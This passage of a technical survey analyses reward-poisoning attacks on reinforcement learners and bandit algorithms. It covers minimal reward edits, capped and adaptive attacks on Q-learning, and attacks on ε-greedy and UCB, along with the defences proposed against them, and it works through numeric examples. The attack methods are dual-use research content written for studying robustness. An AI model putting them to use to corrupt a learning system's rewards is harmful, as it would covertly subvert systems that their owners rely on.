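An attacker can therefore make the controller follow only linear policies that are optimal for some quadratic loss. Ma and colleagues met this condition by having the attacker choose a loss function and calculate the target policy from it. The attacker's problem is also harder than with the tabular learner, because the controller fits its loss function under constraints of its own. Ma and colleagues replaced this problem with a stricter, convex one. Any solution to the convex problem still works as an attack, but it may make larger edits than necessary.

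They tested the attack on a simulated vehicle whose controller learned from 400 records of random driving. On clean data, the controller learned to drive to (0, 0). The attacker wanted it to stop near (0, 1) and succeeded by changing the rewards by a Euclidean distance of 0.73, or about 0.04 for a typical reward. The controller learned exactly the target policy, which differed from the policy learned on clean data almost entirely in the constant push. When the attacker minimised the sum of the changes, altering 10 of the 400 rewards was enough.

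### False costs and Q-learning

An edit designed for a planner might not redirect a Q-learner, because Q-learning doesn't build a model of its environment and plan with it. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, showed the conditions under which it does. Their agent minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, which only reverses the signs.

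Attackers differ in what they know. An omniscient attacker knows the transition probabilities and the true cost of every action in every state, and sees what the agent does. A peer attacker has only the information the agent has, an ignorant attacker sees only past costs, and a blind attacker sees nothing. Calculating a precise edit in advance requires roughly the omniscient attacker's knowledge.

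The attacker always reports the same false cost for the same state and action. Huang and Zhu call such attacks stealthy, arguing that consistent falsehoods are hard to detect, though a defender who could check a single altered cost against the true one would still notice. Consistency also simplifies the mathematics, because the false costs are the costs of some other task, which the agent learns. If the false costs are bounded and the learning rate shrinks suitably, Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the correct Q-values for the falsified task, which is not guaranteed under an adaptive attack.

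Huang and Zhu then gave an exact condition for the agent to end up with the target policy. Written in terms of rewards, it requires for every state s and every action a other than the target action that

false reward for a in s + γ × expected V in the next state < V(s)

where V is the value of following the target policy under the false rewards. In other words, the agent must lose by departing from the target policy for one step and then returning to it. In the two-state task, the target policy is worth 7.2 in X, so an agent that stays once and then goes gets the reward for staying plus 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48. The reward for staying must therefore be below 0.72, which again means a cut of 0.28.

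They also found a region of safety around the true costs. If no cost changes by more than some amount, no Q-value can change by more than that amount divided by 1 − γ. To reverse the agent's preference in X, the attacker must close the gap between the Q-values 10 and 7.2, which requires moving at least one of them by 1.4 or more. Since 1 − γ is 0.1, the attacker must change some reward by at least 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14, the same limit as before.

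In Huang and Zhu's example, an agent controls the valve of a hydroelectric reservoir with three water levels. The right policy opens the valve when the reservoir is full, but the attacker wants it shut then so that the reservoir overflows. A simple calculation shows that no attack can succeed if it changes every cost by less than 3.532. Their exact condition shows that the attacker needs a change of about 17.7, which is about five times as large. In the two-state task, the simpler calculation gives the exact answer.

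Some attackers can falsify costs only in certain states. Whether they can still impose the target policy generally depends on the true costs in the other states, but Huang and Zhu give a condition on the transition probabilities under which they can do so whatever those costs are. The reservoir meets this condition when the target policy is to keep the valve shut at the full level and open it at both lower levels, even if the attacker can falsify costs only at the full level. The attacker makes the costs at the full level very high, so the agent opens the valve at the lower levels to avoid reaching it. At the full level, the attacker makes opening the valve cost more than keeping it shut, so the agent keeps it shut. Protecting the costs at the lower levels therefore would not stop the attacker from controlling what the agent does there.

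### An attacker who does not know the learner

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who knows the environment's rewards and transitions but not the learner's algorithm. In the planning version, the attacker first changes the environment, and the agent then finds the best policy for the changed environment. Any correct planning method leads to the same result, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the agent uses.

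Their agent maximises its average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. This suits tasks that never end, such as managing an inventory. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, extended the results to discounted rewards. Both versions give each policy a score, which is the average reward per step or, with discounting, the expected discounted sum multiplied by 1 − γ. The attack succeeds if

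score of the target policy ≥ score of any other policy + ε

With 20 states and five actions, there are about 95 trillion policies other than the target. But Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only has to check the target's 80 neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state. Finding the smallest reward edit is therefore again a convex problem with linear constraints, and a solution always exists.

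The cost is the distance between the old and new rewards over all pairs of states and actions. To bound it, they calculate how much the attacker would have to lower the reward for each unwanted action if that were the only kind of change allowed:

χ(s, a) = (neighbour's score − target's score + ε) / (share of time the neighbour spends in s)

If the result is negative, χ is zero, because the target policy already beats that neighbour by the margin. The division is needed because lowering a reward that the neighbour rarely collects has little effect on its score. Lowering every unwanted action's reward by its χ is a successful attack, so the smallest successful edit is no larger than the norm of all the χ values. It is at least half the largest χ times a number that measures how similar the effects of different actions are. This number is 1 if all state-action pairs lead to the same distribution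 of next states, and 0 if two pairs have no possible next state in common, which makes the lower bound zero.

In the two-state task with discounting, staying scores 1 and going scores 0.72. An agent that stays spends all its time in X, so χ is (1 − 0.72)/1 = 0.28 without the margin. The proofs assume that the agent has some chance of visiting every state under every policy. The formula gives the right cut here even though an agent that stays never visits Y, which violates that assumption.

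An attacker who also raises the rewards for target actions can often make smaller changes. In the two-state task, the largest single change must be 0.28 if the attacker only lowers the reward for staying, but 0.14 if all three rewards can change. Rakhsha and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a chain of four states, where attacks that left the rewards for target actions alone could require much larger changes. Leaving those rewards alone is still useful when every reward altered during training counts toward the size of the attack, because the attacker then changes nothing while the agent follows the target policy.

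Knowing the environment exactly is a strong assumption. A larger margin offers some protection against mistakes, but it also requires a larger edit to the rewards, as the four-state simulations showed. Some reward edit always worked in those simulations. Calculating the attack took about 0.01 seconds for four states and 0.8 seconds for 100.

### Changing where actions lead

An attacker can sometimes influence what happens after an action more easily than the reward for it. Rakhsha and colleagues mention inventory management, where market supply and demand determine how stock levels change. But altering transitions is less reliable than altering rewards. If all rewards are equal, for example, no change to the transitions can make one policy better than another.

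In the two-state task, the attacker cannot make going optimal by changing only the transitions and has to change at least one reward. An agent that stays whenever it is in X earns at least 0.8 at every step, wherever its actions lead, because its only possible rewards are 1 and 0.8. An agent that goes whenever it is in X never earns more than 0.8 in a step, so staying remains better.

The calculation is harder too, because changing a transition alters how often the agent visits every state. The problem is no longer convex in general, and Rakhsha and colleagues searched for approximate solutions. With 100 states, the search took about 157 seconds. In the four-state chain, changing transitions alone could not achieve a margin above 0.85.

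An attacker who can change both rewards and transitions has more options. In the extended study, Rakhsha and colleagues assign a cost to each kind of change and add the two costs for each state and action. To make unwanted actions less attractive, their attacker first redirects them from high-value states towards the lowest-value state, for as long as this costs less than cutting their rewards, and then cuts the rewards by whatever is still needed. The cost of this attack is an upper bound on the lowest possible cost. Redirecting is most effective when some states are worth much more than others. In simulations, combining the two kinds of change lowered the cost of the attack.

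### A learner that expects a minimal edit

An attacker who makes the smallest possible edit stops as soon as the target policy wins by the margin, so at least one alternative loses by exactly that margin. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, use this clue to defend a learner that sees only the poisoned rewards.

They assume that the attacker knows the environment fully, minimises the Euclidean distance, and uses the same margin condition as Rakhsha and colleagues. The learner knows the transitions and can identify the target policy, because it is the best one under the poisoned rewards. It then looks for neighbours of the target policy that lose by exactly the margin. The attacker may have made these look worse than they are, and the direction of the change follows from the geometry of the smallest edit. Only its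 size remains unknown. The learner chooses a policy to

maximise the score under the poisoned rewards

subject to the condition that, for each suspect neighbour, the policy's true score would be no lower if the attacker had made a larger edit against that neighbour.

This is a linear program, and its solution has the best worst-case score over all the true rewards consistent with what the learner sees. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the solution scores at least as high under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. The learner can calculate the poisoned score, which gives it a guaranteed minimum for the true one. The target policy can be arbitrarily bad under the true rewards.

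In the two-state task, for example, if the margin is small enough to ignore, the smallest Euclidean edit leaves rewards of 0.846 for staying, 0.938 in Y and 0.015 for going, so both choices appear to be worth about 8.46. An undefended learner goes, which is really worth 7.2. The defended learner allows for the possibility that staying is better than it looks, by an unknown amount. It chooses at random each time it is in X, staying with a probability of about 0.89. This policy is worth 8.46 whether the attacker made a large edit, a small one or none. The defence therefore reduces the loss from 2.8 to about 1.54 without recovering the true rewards.

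Banihashem and colleagues simulated a chain of four states in which the attacker's target policy had a true score of −0.42, the defence policy 0.03 and the optimal policy 0.34. They also bounded how much worse the defence policy can be than the target policy, provided that a condition holds on how often the two policies visit certain states and actions. If the condition fails, the defence policy can be arbitrarily worse than the target policy under some true rewards.

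The defence also depends on what the learner knows about the margin. If the learner knows only an upper limit, it can take the smallest gap it observes as the margin, and after a real attack it ends up with the same policy as if it had known the true margin. But if nobody has attacked and the best policy naturally wins by less than the limit, the learner may give up some reward to guard against an edit that never happened. If the limit is too low, the learner finds nothing suspicious and adopts the target policy. Random errors added to the rewards after the attack cause a similar problem by disturbing the exact gaps the learner looks for. In simulations, these errors reduced the defence's score, but it still did better than no defence.

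An attacker who knows about the defence can exploit this dependence by choosing a larger margin. Suppose the learner in the two-state task allows for margins of up to 0.1 in score. The attacker can defeat the defence completely by changing the rewards so that going wins by slightly more than 0.1, which increases the Euclidean edit size from about 0.21 to just over 0.28. Banihashem and colleagues recognise this problem and leave the case where attacker and learner anticipate each other to future work.

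## Theory of attacks on a learner during training, with a limit on each change

The attackers in those studies work out every change in advance. Zhang and colleagues analysed an attacker who chooses each change while a Q-learner trains. They capped each change and studied how long the attacker needs to impose a target policy.

### What counts as cost

The attacker sees the learner's Q-table and each state, action and true reward. At each step, it can raise or lower the reward by up to Δ. The learner picks an action at random with probability ε.

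Zhang and colleagues define the attack cost as the expected number of off-target steps. A step is off-target if the Q-table favours a wrong action in at least one state the attacker cares about, even if the agent is in a different state at the time. They call an attack feasible if this number stays finite however long training lasts, which means the learner eventually adopts the target policy and keeps it.

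The cap limits the size of each change but not their total. Suppose a Q-learner in the two-state task has finished learning, so that its entries in X are 10 for staying and 7.2 for going, and its learning rate is 0.5. If the cap allows it, a single cut of just over 5.6 to the reward for staying brings that entry below 7.2, and the agent then prefers to go. If the cap is 0.3, the attacker can cut the reward by 0.3 each time the agent stays, and the entry falls below 7.2 after 53 stays. The single large cut therefore takes far fewer off-target steps.

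The attacker also has to keep changing rewards after the agent complies. Whenever the agent tries staying again, the true reward would push the entry back above 7.2, so the attacker has to cut that reward too, by about 0.28. These cuts add nothing to the cost, because the learner is already on target, but later studies that sum the reward changes do count them.

### How far capped changes can move the Q-table

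Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on what any attacker can do under the cap, even one who adapts the changes to the learner. The proof compares the attacked learner with two imaginary learners that start from the same Q-table, visit the same states and take the same actions. One receives the true reward plus Δ at every step, and the other the true reward minus Δ.

At each update, the learner with the bonus receives at least as much reward as the attacked learner. If all its entries were at least as high as the attacked learner's before the update, its estimate of the next state's value is also at least as high, and so is its new entry. Since the tables start out equal, this holds at every step. By the same argument, the entries of the learner with the penalty are never higher than the attacked learner's, so the attacked table always lies between the other two.

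The two imaginary learners receive a constant bonus or penalty, so the ordinary convergence theorem for Q-learning applies to them. Each learns the correct Q-values for its own altered task. An extra Δ at every step is worth Δ/(1 − γ) in total, and so, in the long run,

true Q(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ attacked Q(s, a) ≤ true Q(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ)

apart from an error that shrinks to zero. The agent must keep trying every action in every state. Its learning rates must also shrink at a suitable speed: their sum has to be infinite, but the sum of their squares has to be finite.

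Huang and Zhu found the same bound for false costs that depend only on the state and action. The new proof covers every sequence of capped changes, including those under which the Q-table never converges. No tighter bound is possible in general, because an attacker can reach the upper bound by adding Δ at every step and the lower bound by subtracting it.

### Caps that are too small

To reverse a preference, an attacker can at most push the better action's Q-value down by Δ/(1 − γ) and the other's up by the same amount. If the gap between them is larger than 2Δ/(1 − γ), the preference survives. This gives two thresholds:

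Δ₁ = ½(1 − γ) × the smallest gap, over all states, between the best action and the next best

Δ₂ = ½(1 − γ) × the largest gap, over all states, between the best action and the best target action

If the cap is below Δ₁, the agent eventually learns the optimal policy despite the attack. If the cap is below Δ₂, the attacker cannot make the agent learn the whole target policy, but the agent may not learn the optimal policy either.

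In the two-state task, both thresholds are 0.14, the same as the limit for an attacker who edits the reward table in advance. Watching the learner therefore doesn't let the attacker succeed with smaller changes in this task.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that designers could protect an agent by choosing rewards that leave large gaps between the best action and the rest. This helps if the attacker's cap is a fixed amount. For example, multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the thresholds by ten. But multiplying rewards doesn't help against an attacker whose cap is a percentage of the usual reward, because that cap also grows tenfold.

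### A cap large enough for a fixed attack

Zhang and colleagues also found a cap above which a non-adaptive attack is certain to work. They started from the Q-table that the attacker wants the agent to learn. In each target state, the Q-values in this table are the true ones, raised by Δ/(1 + γ) for the target actions and lowered by the same amount for the others. The attacker then calculates the rewards that would produce this table.

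These rewards respect the cap. The reward for an action equals its Q-value minus γ times the best Q-value expected in the next state. If no Q-value moves by more than Δ/(1 + γ), no reward can move by more than (1 + γ) times that amount, which is Δ. The target actions come out ahead if 2Δ/(1 + γ) is larger than the gap they have to overcome, so the attack works whenever the cap exceeds

Δ₃ = ½(1 + γ) × the largest gap between the best action and the best target action

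In the two-state task, Δ₃ is ½ × 1.9 × 2.8 = 2.66. At that cap, the construction brings both Q-values in X to 8.6 by cutting the reward for staying by 0.14 and raising the reward for going by 1.4. Slightly larger changes make the agent go, so an attacker can succeed with no single change much above 1.4, well below Δ₃.

For an attack that has some gap to overcome, Δ₃ is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times Δ₂. That factor is 19 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 199 for 0.99. These theorems don't establish whether an attack can succeed when the cap is between Δ₂ and Δ₃. Huang and Zhu's exact condition gives the smallest cap at which a non-adaptive attack can work, but the attack it produces stays the same if the cap is larger, so a larger cap doesn't make it faster.

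### Why a fixed attack can be slow

A non-adaptive attack changes what the agent eventually learns, but not how fast it explores. Zhang and colleagues bounded the number of off-target steps under such an attack by a multiple of L⁵, where L is the longest the agent may need, from any starting point, to try every action in every state.

The bound relies on *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003), which studied learning rates that shrink in proportion to 1/t^ω, where t is time and ω lies between ½ and 1. Zhang and colleagues took ω close to ½ for simplicity, which gives the fifth power. Even-Dar and Mansour found that these rates give a convergence time polynomial in 1/(1 − γ), whereas a rate of 1/t can make it exponential in 1/(1 − γ).

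L can grow exponentially with the number of states. Zhang and colleagues show this with a chain of five states. The goal is at the right-hand end, and the agent starts next to it and can move left or right. Every move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives a further 1. The best policy always moves right. The attacker wants the agent to move right everywhere except at the left-hand end, where it should keep moving left into the wall.

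If ε is 0.1, the agent chooses at random on one step in 10. Half of those choices agree with its preference, so an agent that prefers to move right goes left on only one step in 20. By Zhang and colleagues' recursion, the agent takes 8,040 steps on average to reach the left-hand end. In a chain of six states it would take about 153,000 steps, and each further state multiplies the time by about 19. The attacker can't change the agent's preference at the left-hand end until the agent gets there.

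This makes the upper bound for the non-adaptive attack exponential in the number of states, but it doesn't prove that every non-adaptive attack takes that long. Some fixed set of rewards might first draw the agent to the left and only later teach it to go right. The evidence against this comes from simulations.

### How an adaptive attack saves time

An attacker who can read the Q-table can steer the agent to the states where it still has to learn the attacker's target action. Zhang and colleagues' Fast Adaptive Attack does this for one target state at a time, starting with the one farthest from the agent's starting point. It changes the rewards so that the agent prefers to travel to that state and learns the target action there. The attack then moves on to the next target state.

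The order matters because the attacker wants to preserve what the agent has already learned. If the attacker taught the agent to move right from the second state before dealing with the left-hand end, the agent would have trouble getting past the second state. Working from left to right avoids this. In the middle of the chain, the agent first learns to go left, which is wrong there, and the attacker corrects this on the way back.

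If the cap is large enough never to restrict the attack, the expected number of off-target steps is at most

kSAH/(1 − ε) + A/(1 − ε) × (A/ε)^k × D

where k is the number of target states, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and H the length of the longest episode. D is the greatest expected travel time between any two states, when the agent takes the quickest route but still makes random moves.

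The left-hand term covers teaching the agent, since the attacker needs on average at most A/(1 − ε) visits to a state to make the agent prefer a given action there. The other term covers the agent's travel between states. Once the agent has learned the target action in a state, that action may take it the wrong way, and the agent then needs a lucky random move to continue. In the worst case, each such state multiplies the travel time by A/ε.

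In a grid world, D grows no faster than the square of the number of states, S. The whole bound is therefore polynomial in S if k grows no faster than log S and H grows no faster than S. If the attacker wants to dictate the action in every state, k equals S and this bound is exponential too. It also grows without limit as ε approaches zero, because the proof allows for any order of target states, including bad ones.

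### Results on the five-state chain

The thresholds for the chain follow from its rewards. With γ = 0.9, moving right from the left-hand end is worth 0.385, and bumping into the wall once first is worth 0.247. The gap of 0.1385 is the smallest in the chain and the only one the attacker has to overcome. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are therefore both 0.0069, and Δ₃ is 0.132. Zhang and colleagues have no formula for the cap that the adaptive attack needs, but found by simulation that a cap of 1 was enough.

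Each attack was run 1,000 times. With a cap of 0.2, the non-adaptive attack left an average of 9,430 off-target steps in the first 100,000 steps of training. A right-moving agent needs 8,040 steps to reach the left-hand end, so waiting for it to get there probably accounts for most of the off-target steps. With a cap of 1, the Fast Adaptive Attack left an average of only 30.4.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for better attacks by treating the attacker as a reinforcement learner too. The attacker's state includes the victim's Q-table, its action is the change to the reward, and its loss measures how far the table is from the target. They trained the attacker with TD3, a standard algorithm for actions that can take any value in a range. When TD3 started from the Fast Adaptive Attack and learned to adjust it, the average fell to 13 steps with the same cap of 1.

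The figures of 9,430 and 30.4 come from different caps, so their ratio of about 310 doesn't measure the benefit of watching the learner. Zhang and colleagues compared attacks at equal caps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. A larger cap only slightly improved the best non-adaptive attack they found, and its cost remained large. The adaptive attacks were much faster at a cap of 1, which is ten times the size of the reward for an ordinary move, but their advantage shrank with the cap and was gone at 0.1. Watching the learner therefore helps most when the attacker can also make large changes.

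They also ran an experiment with a cap of 2 on chains of 3 to 12 states. The cost of the best non-adaptive attack they found grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain, while the cost of the adaptive attacks grew linearly. Linear growth is better than their theorem guarantees. The attacker wants a particular action in every state short of the goal, so the number of target states, k, grows with the chain, and the theorem's factor (A/ε)^k grows exponentially. With four target states, it is already 20⁴, or 160,000.

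### Weighing the chain experiments

Every attack appeared to work even with caps below the thresholds used in the proofs: 0.1 for the non-adaptive attack and below 1 for the adaptive one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these thresholds are not tight. The lowest cap they tested was more than 14 times Δ₂, so the experiment did not cover the caps at which, according to the theory, an attack must fail.

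The non-adaptive attack's success with a cap of 0.1 is puzzling. Such an attack can at most raise the reward for bumping into the wall to 0 and lower the reward for each move towards the goal by 0.1. Moving right from the left-hand end is then still worth about 0.04, compared with 0 for bumping into the wall forever, so a learner that converged on these rewards would move right. The result may therefore depend on a detail of the simulation, such as a time limit on episodes. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as feasible if its cost was far below 100,000 steps, and no finite run can show that an attack would work forever.

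The Q-learners in these experiments all used a constant learning rate of 0.9. The convergence theorem requires the learning rate to shrink over time, so neither the bound on attacked Q-values nor the guarantee for the non-adaptive attack formally covers these learners. According to *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024), estimates made with a constant rate generally keep fluctuating around an average that differs from the true values. The difference is roughly proportional to the rate when the rate is small. Averaging the estimates over time doesn't remove this error. When rewards or moves are partly random, an attacker might therefore reverse a narrow preference with a cap below the threshold.

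The gap matters less for the chain, because its moves and rewards involve no chance. In such a task, the two imaginary learners in the proof converge even with a constant rate, so the bound should still hold. The high rate probably had more effect on the speed of the adaptive attack. At a rate of 0.1, the attacker would need a change nine times as large to move a Q-table entry as far, so the totals of 30.4 and 13 steps come from a learner that is unusually easy to redirect.

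The chain also suits the adaptive attack because the attacker only has to reverse the agent's preference in one state, the one hardest for the agent to reach. In the two-state task, the agent starts in the state that matters, so steering it between states would gain the attacker nothing. A successful attack on the chain does little harm, because the agent starts beside the goal and still moves right from there, earning almost as much as before. Off-target steps measure how long the attacker takes to gain control, so an attack can score well while barely affecting the agent's performance.

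### Larger tasks

Zhang and colleagues also tried chains of 6 and 12 states and a 10 × 10 grid with two different target policies. When TD3 started from scratch, it never achieved all the target actions in any of the four experiments. The researchers suspect that it rarely came across the target states that were harder to reach, because it explored by adding random noise to its changes. Starting TD3 from the Fast Adaptive Attack solved this problem. For one of the grid's target policies, the combined method needed about 500 steps, compared with about 1,000 for the Fast Adaptive Attack alone. For the other, there was little room for improvement, because the target actions already led the agent from each target state to the next.

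Zhang and colleagues also attacked a neural network that had learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The attacker wanted the network to perform as badly as possible and had no target policy. A TD3 attack made the network's performance fall much faster than subtracting 1.1 from every reward did. To keep the attacker's problem manageable, they froze every layer except the last, so the network could relearn only part of what it knew. They describe the experiment as relatively simple, and it is weak evidence about networks in which every layer is trained.

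### When even the best attacker is slow

The polynomial bound for grid worlds doesn't extend to every environment. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, studied a teacher who sees the Q-table and controls only the rewards, without a cap. The teacher may want any policy, so the mathematics applies equally to an attacker. In the hardest tasks, the expected teaching time is at most proportional to

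SAH × (1/(p(1 − ε)))^D

where p is the smallest nonzero probability of any move and D is now the number of moves needed to reach the least accessible state. In this formula ε is the probability of taking an action other than the preferred one. They also proved a nearly matching lower bound, which no way of choosing the rewards can beat.

The proof of the lower bound uses a corridor that leads to a group of states where the agent still has something to learn. Even an agent that prefers to go forward advances with probability only p(1 − ε) at each step, and otherwise falls into a trap where it stays until the episode ends. It needs D successful moves in a row to get through, so the expected number of attempts grows exponentially with D. Rewards can influence what the agent prefers, but not its random choices or where its actions lead.

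This upper bound has no term that grows exponentially with the number of target states, which helps explain the linear results on the chains. Moves on the chains always succeed, so p is 1, and the agent departs from its preferred action one step in 20. The exponential factor is (1/0.95)³, or about 1.17, for five states and 1.67 for twelve. But the result assumes that the teacher can always find a reward large enough to move an action to the top or bottom of the agent's ranking. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues leave open how long teaching takes when rewards must stay within a fixed range.

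### Defending against an attacker who adapts

A defence designed for a fixed edit to the data may fail against an attacker who adapts. Park, Fazel and Dvijotham note in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that research on certificates of protection against data poisoning has mostly assumed an attacker who alters part of a dataset before training. They extend the certificates to cover attackers who observe the learning process and respond to it.

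*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) models the problem as a game of T rounds between a defender and an adaptive attacker. One of its algorithms learns during the game which setting of a defence works best. The algorithm's total shortfall against the best fixed setting grows roughly as the square root of T, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. This guarantee is relative to the best fixed setting, which may itself protect the agent poorly.

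*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains an agent against a population of attackers that learn alongside it. In this setting, an adaptive attacker reads the agent's record of past interactions instead of a changing Q-table. The attackers have no strict cap on each change, but they incur a penalty if their average change exceeds a budget. In the experiments, training against this population also made the agent more resistant to adaptive attackers.

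## Theory of attacks charged by their running total

Zhang and colleagues limit the size of each change to a reward but let the attacker make as many changes as it wants, even after the learner has complied. Other researchers measure an attack by the total size of its changes over the whole of training. By this measure, changing 1,000 rewards by 0.1 each counts the same as changing a single reward by 100.

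### Two levers

Suppose a learner chooses repeatedly between two levers, one that pays 1 and one that pays 0. The attacker wants it to pull the worse lever, and has to make that lever look better by a margin of 0.1. The difference between the levers must therefore shift by 1.1. The learner makes 10,000 pulls in all and, under the attack, pulls the unwanted lever (the one that really pays 1) 100 times. Three attacks create the same false difference:

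| Attack | Largest single change | Rewards changed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the better lever by 1.1 | 1.1 | 100 | 110 |
| Cut the better lever by 0.55 and raise the worse one by 0.55 | 0.55 | 10,000 | 5,500 |
| Raise the worse lever by 1.1 | 1.1 | 9,900 | 10,890 |

An attacker who wants to keep the largest single change small would split the shift evenly between the levers. But an even split changes the reward on every pull, so its running total is 50 times that of the cut.

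The cuts add up to a small total only because they make the learner mostly stop pulling the better lever. If it kept pulling that lever on 9,900 of its 10,000 pulls, the same cut would total 10,890. The attacker relies on the learner quickly abandoning whatever looks worse, so misleading an efficient learner takes a smaller total change in reward than misleading a slow one.

When an attacker edits a stored dataset, the smallest effective change can be the opposite of the smallest one during training, because rarely recorded actions have fewer rewards to alter. If the records come from a learner that pulled the better of two levers 9,900 times in 10,000, lowering that lever's rewards takes a total change of 10,890, while raising the worse lever's rewards takes 110. An attack during training also affects which lever the learner rarely pulls.

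### Attacks on bandits

The lever task is a bandit, a task with only one state in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms. Each arm's rewards vary at random around an average that the learner doesn't know. Websites use bandit algorithms to choose which articles or advertisements to show.

The regret of a good bandit algorithm grows only as fast as log T, where T is the number of rounds. Going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million just doubles log T, so the learner pulls inferior arms very rarely in a long run.

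*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who sees which arm the learner pulls and the true reward, then reports any number it chooses to the learner. The paper notes that large websites often collect rewards in one program and update the learner in another, so an attacker could change the rewards in between. The attack succeeds if the learner pulls the attacker's target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

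An attacker who knows every arm's average reward can cut the rewards of each better arm to slightly below the target's average. Any learner with logarithmic regret then pulls the unwanted arms only about log T times in T rounds, so the running total of changes also grows as log T. Raising the target arm's rewards would require changes on almost every round, and the total would grow in proportion to T. Jun and colleagues confirmed both patterns in simulations with two arms whose average rewards were about 1 and 0.

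Real attackers seldom know the arms' average rewards. They could guess an amount and cut every unwanted arm's reward by it, but the attack fails if that amount is smaller than the largest gap between an unwanted arm's average and the target's, and changes rewards more than necessary if it is much larger. Jun and colleagues therefore designed attacks that estimate the gaps during training, for two common algorithms.

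The ε-greedy algorithm usually pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far and sometimes picks one at random. Whenever it pulls an unwanted arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average below the target arm's, with a margin for chance errors. The attacker never alters the target arm's rewards, so their average still estimates the arm's true value. The learner then pulls unwanted arms only when it explores. If the probability of exploring in round t is 1/t, it explores about 10 times in 10,000 rounds, and with two arms, about half of those pulls go to the unwanted one. In one simulation of this kind, the learner pulled the target arm 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 times without an attack.

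The total cost of this attack grows roughly as

(sum of the gaps) × log T + σK × √(log T)

where K is the number of arms and σ measures how much rewards vary at random. The attacker has to know σ and that the learner uses ε-greedy, but not how often the learner explores.

The other algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest result. In the version that Jun and colleagues attacked, the bonus is 3σ√(log t / N), where t is the current round and N is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm. The bonus grows slowly while the learner neglects an arm, so the learner eventually returns to it. If the attacker keeps the unwanted arm's average at least Δ₀ below the target's, the learner returns only when the bonus exceeds Δ₀. This allows at most

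2 + 9(σ/Δ₀)² × log T

pulls of each unwanted arm. With Δ₀ equal to σ and 10 million rounds, the limit is 147 pulls.

A wider margin can reduce the running total, because the number of unwanted pulls falls with the square of the margin. Suppose a margin of 0.1 in the lever task leaves 100 unwanted pulls, each needing an edit of 1.1, for a total of 110. A margin of 0.2 raises each edit to 1.2 but leaves only about 25 unwanted pulls, so the total falls to about 30.

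An attacker who knows how long training will last can choose the best margin, so the running total grows only as √(log T). Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who doesn't know the length can do as well. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, found an attack that achieves this rate without knowing the length, and proved the first lower bound on the total an attacker needs.

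These low totals can include large individual changes. In the UCB simulations, the attacker made one large cut to an arm's reward near the beginning, when the arm's average still depended on only a few rewards, so the arm looked bad for many rounds. Jun and colleagues assume no limit on such cuts and say that rewards confined to a fixed range would need a new analysis. A later paper, *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes an attack for bounded rewards that changes the learner's actions as well as its rewards.

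### When the attacker does not know the algorithm

Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, removed the need to know the learner's algorithm. Their attacker estimates how far each unwanted arm's average reward exceeds the target's, adds an allowance for error in both estimates, and cuts that arm's reward by the result. They proved that the running total of these cuts grows as log T with high probability against any learner whose regret grows as log T. The attacker still needs to know σ to calculate the allowances.

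The theorem covers a learner only if its regret guarantee holds for rewards that drift as they do under this attack. The usual guarantees apply to arms with fixed averages, but here the cuts change as the estimates improve, and the allowances that separate the arms shrink.

Liu and Shroff compared their attack with those of Jun and colleagues over 100,000 rounds. Liu and Shroff's attack made a slightly larger total change to the rewards against ε-greedy and a much larger one against UCB. Knowing the algorithm therefore helps when the attacker can exploit something specific to it, such as UCB's slow return to an arm that once looked very bad.

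They conclude that no good bandit algorithm can withstand such an attack. But in concurrent work, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme proposed an algorithm that resists corrupted rewards. The results differ because the attacker in the concurrent work must choose a change for every arm before the learner chooses, and the largest change counts toward the attack's total whichever arm the learner pulls. In the lever task, an attacker who cuts the better lever's reward by 1.1 would add 1.1 to the total on each of the 10,000 pulls, making it 11,000 instead of 110.

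For stored data, Liu and Shroff measure an attack by the Euclidean size of its edit. Their example is a news site that collects clicks during the day and updates its learner overnight. In their 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 records, the edits were below 10% of the size of the original rewards for ε-greedy, below 2% for UCB, and below 5% for Thompson sampling, which picks arms by drawing at random from its current beliefs about them. Ma, Jun and colleagues had shown earlier, in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (2018), how to edit stored rewards when the learner sees some information, such as a description of the user, before it chooses.

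### The attacker as a controller

Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes poisoning in the language of control theory, which studies how to steer a system at the lowest cost. The system is the learner, and its condition at any moment consists of how often it has pulled each arm, the average reward it has recorded for each, and the arm it has just chosen. The attacker steers it by adding a number to each reward. Zhu calls this "adversarial reward shaping", and gives as an example the following charge for each step:

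(reward change)² + λ if the learner pulls an unwanted arm

The attacker wants to minimise the sum of these charges, and λ sets how much an unwanted pull matters compared with a change to the reward.

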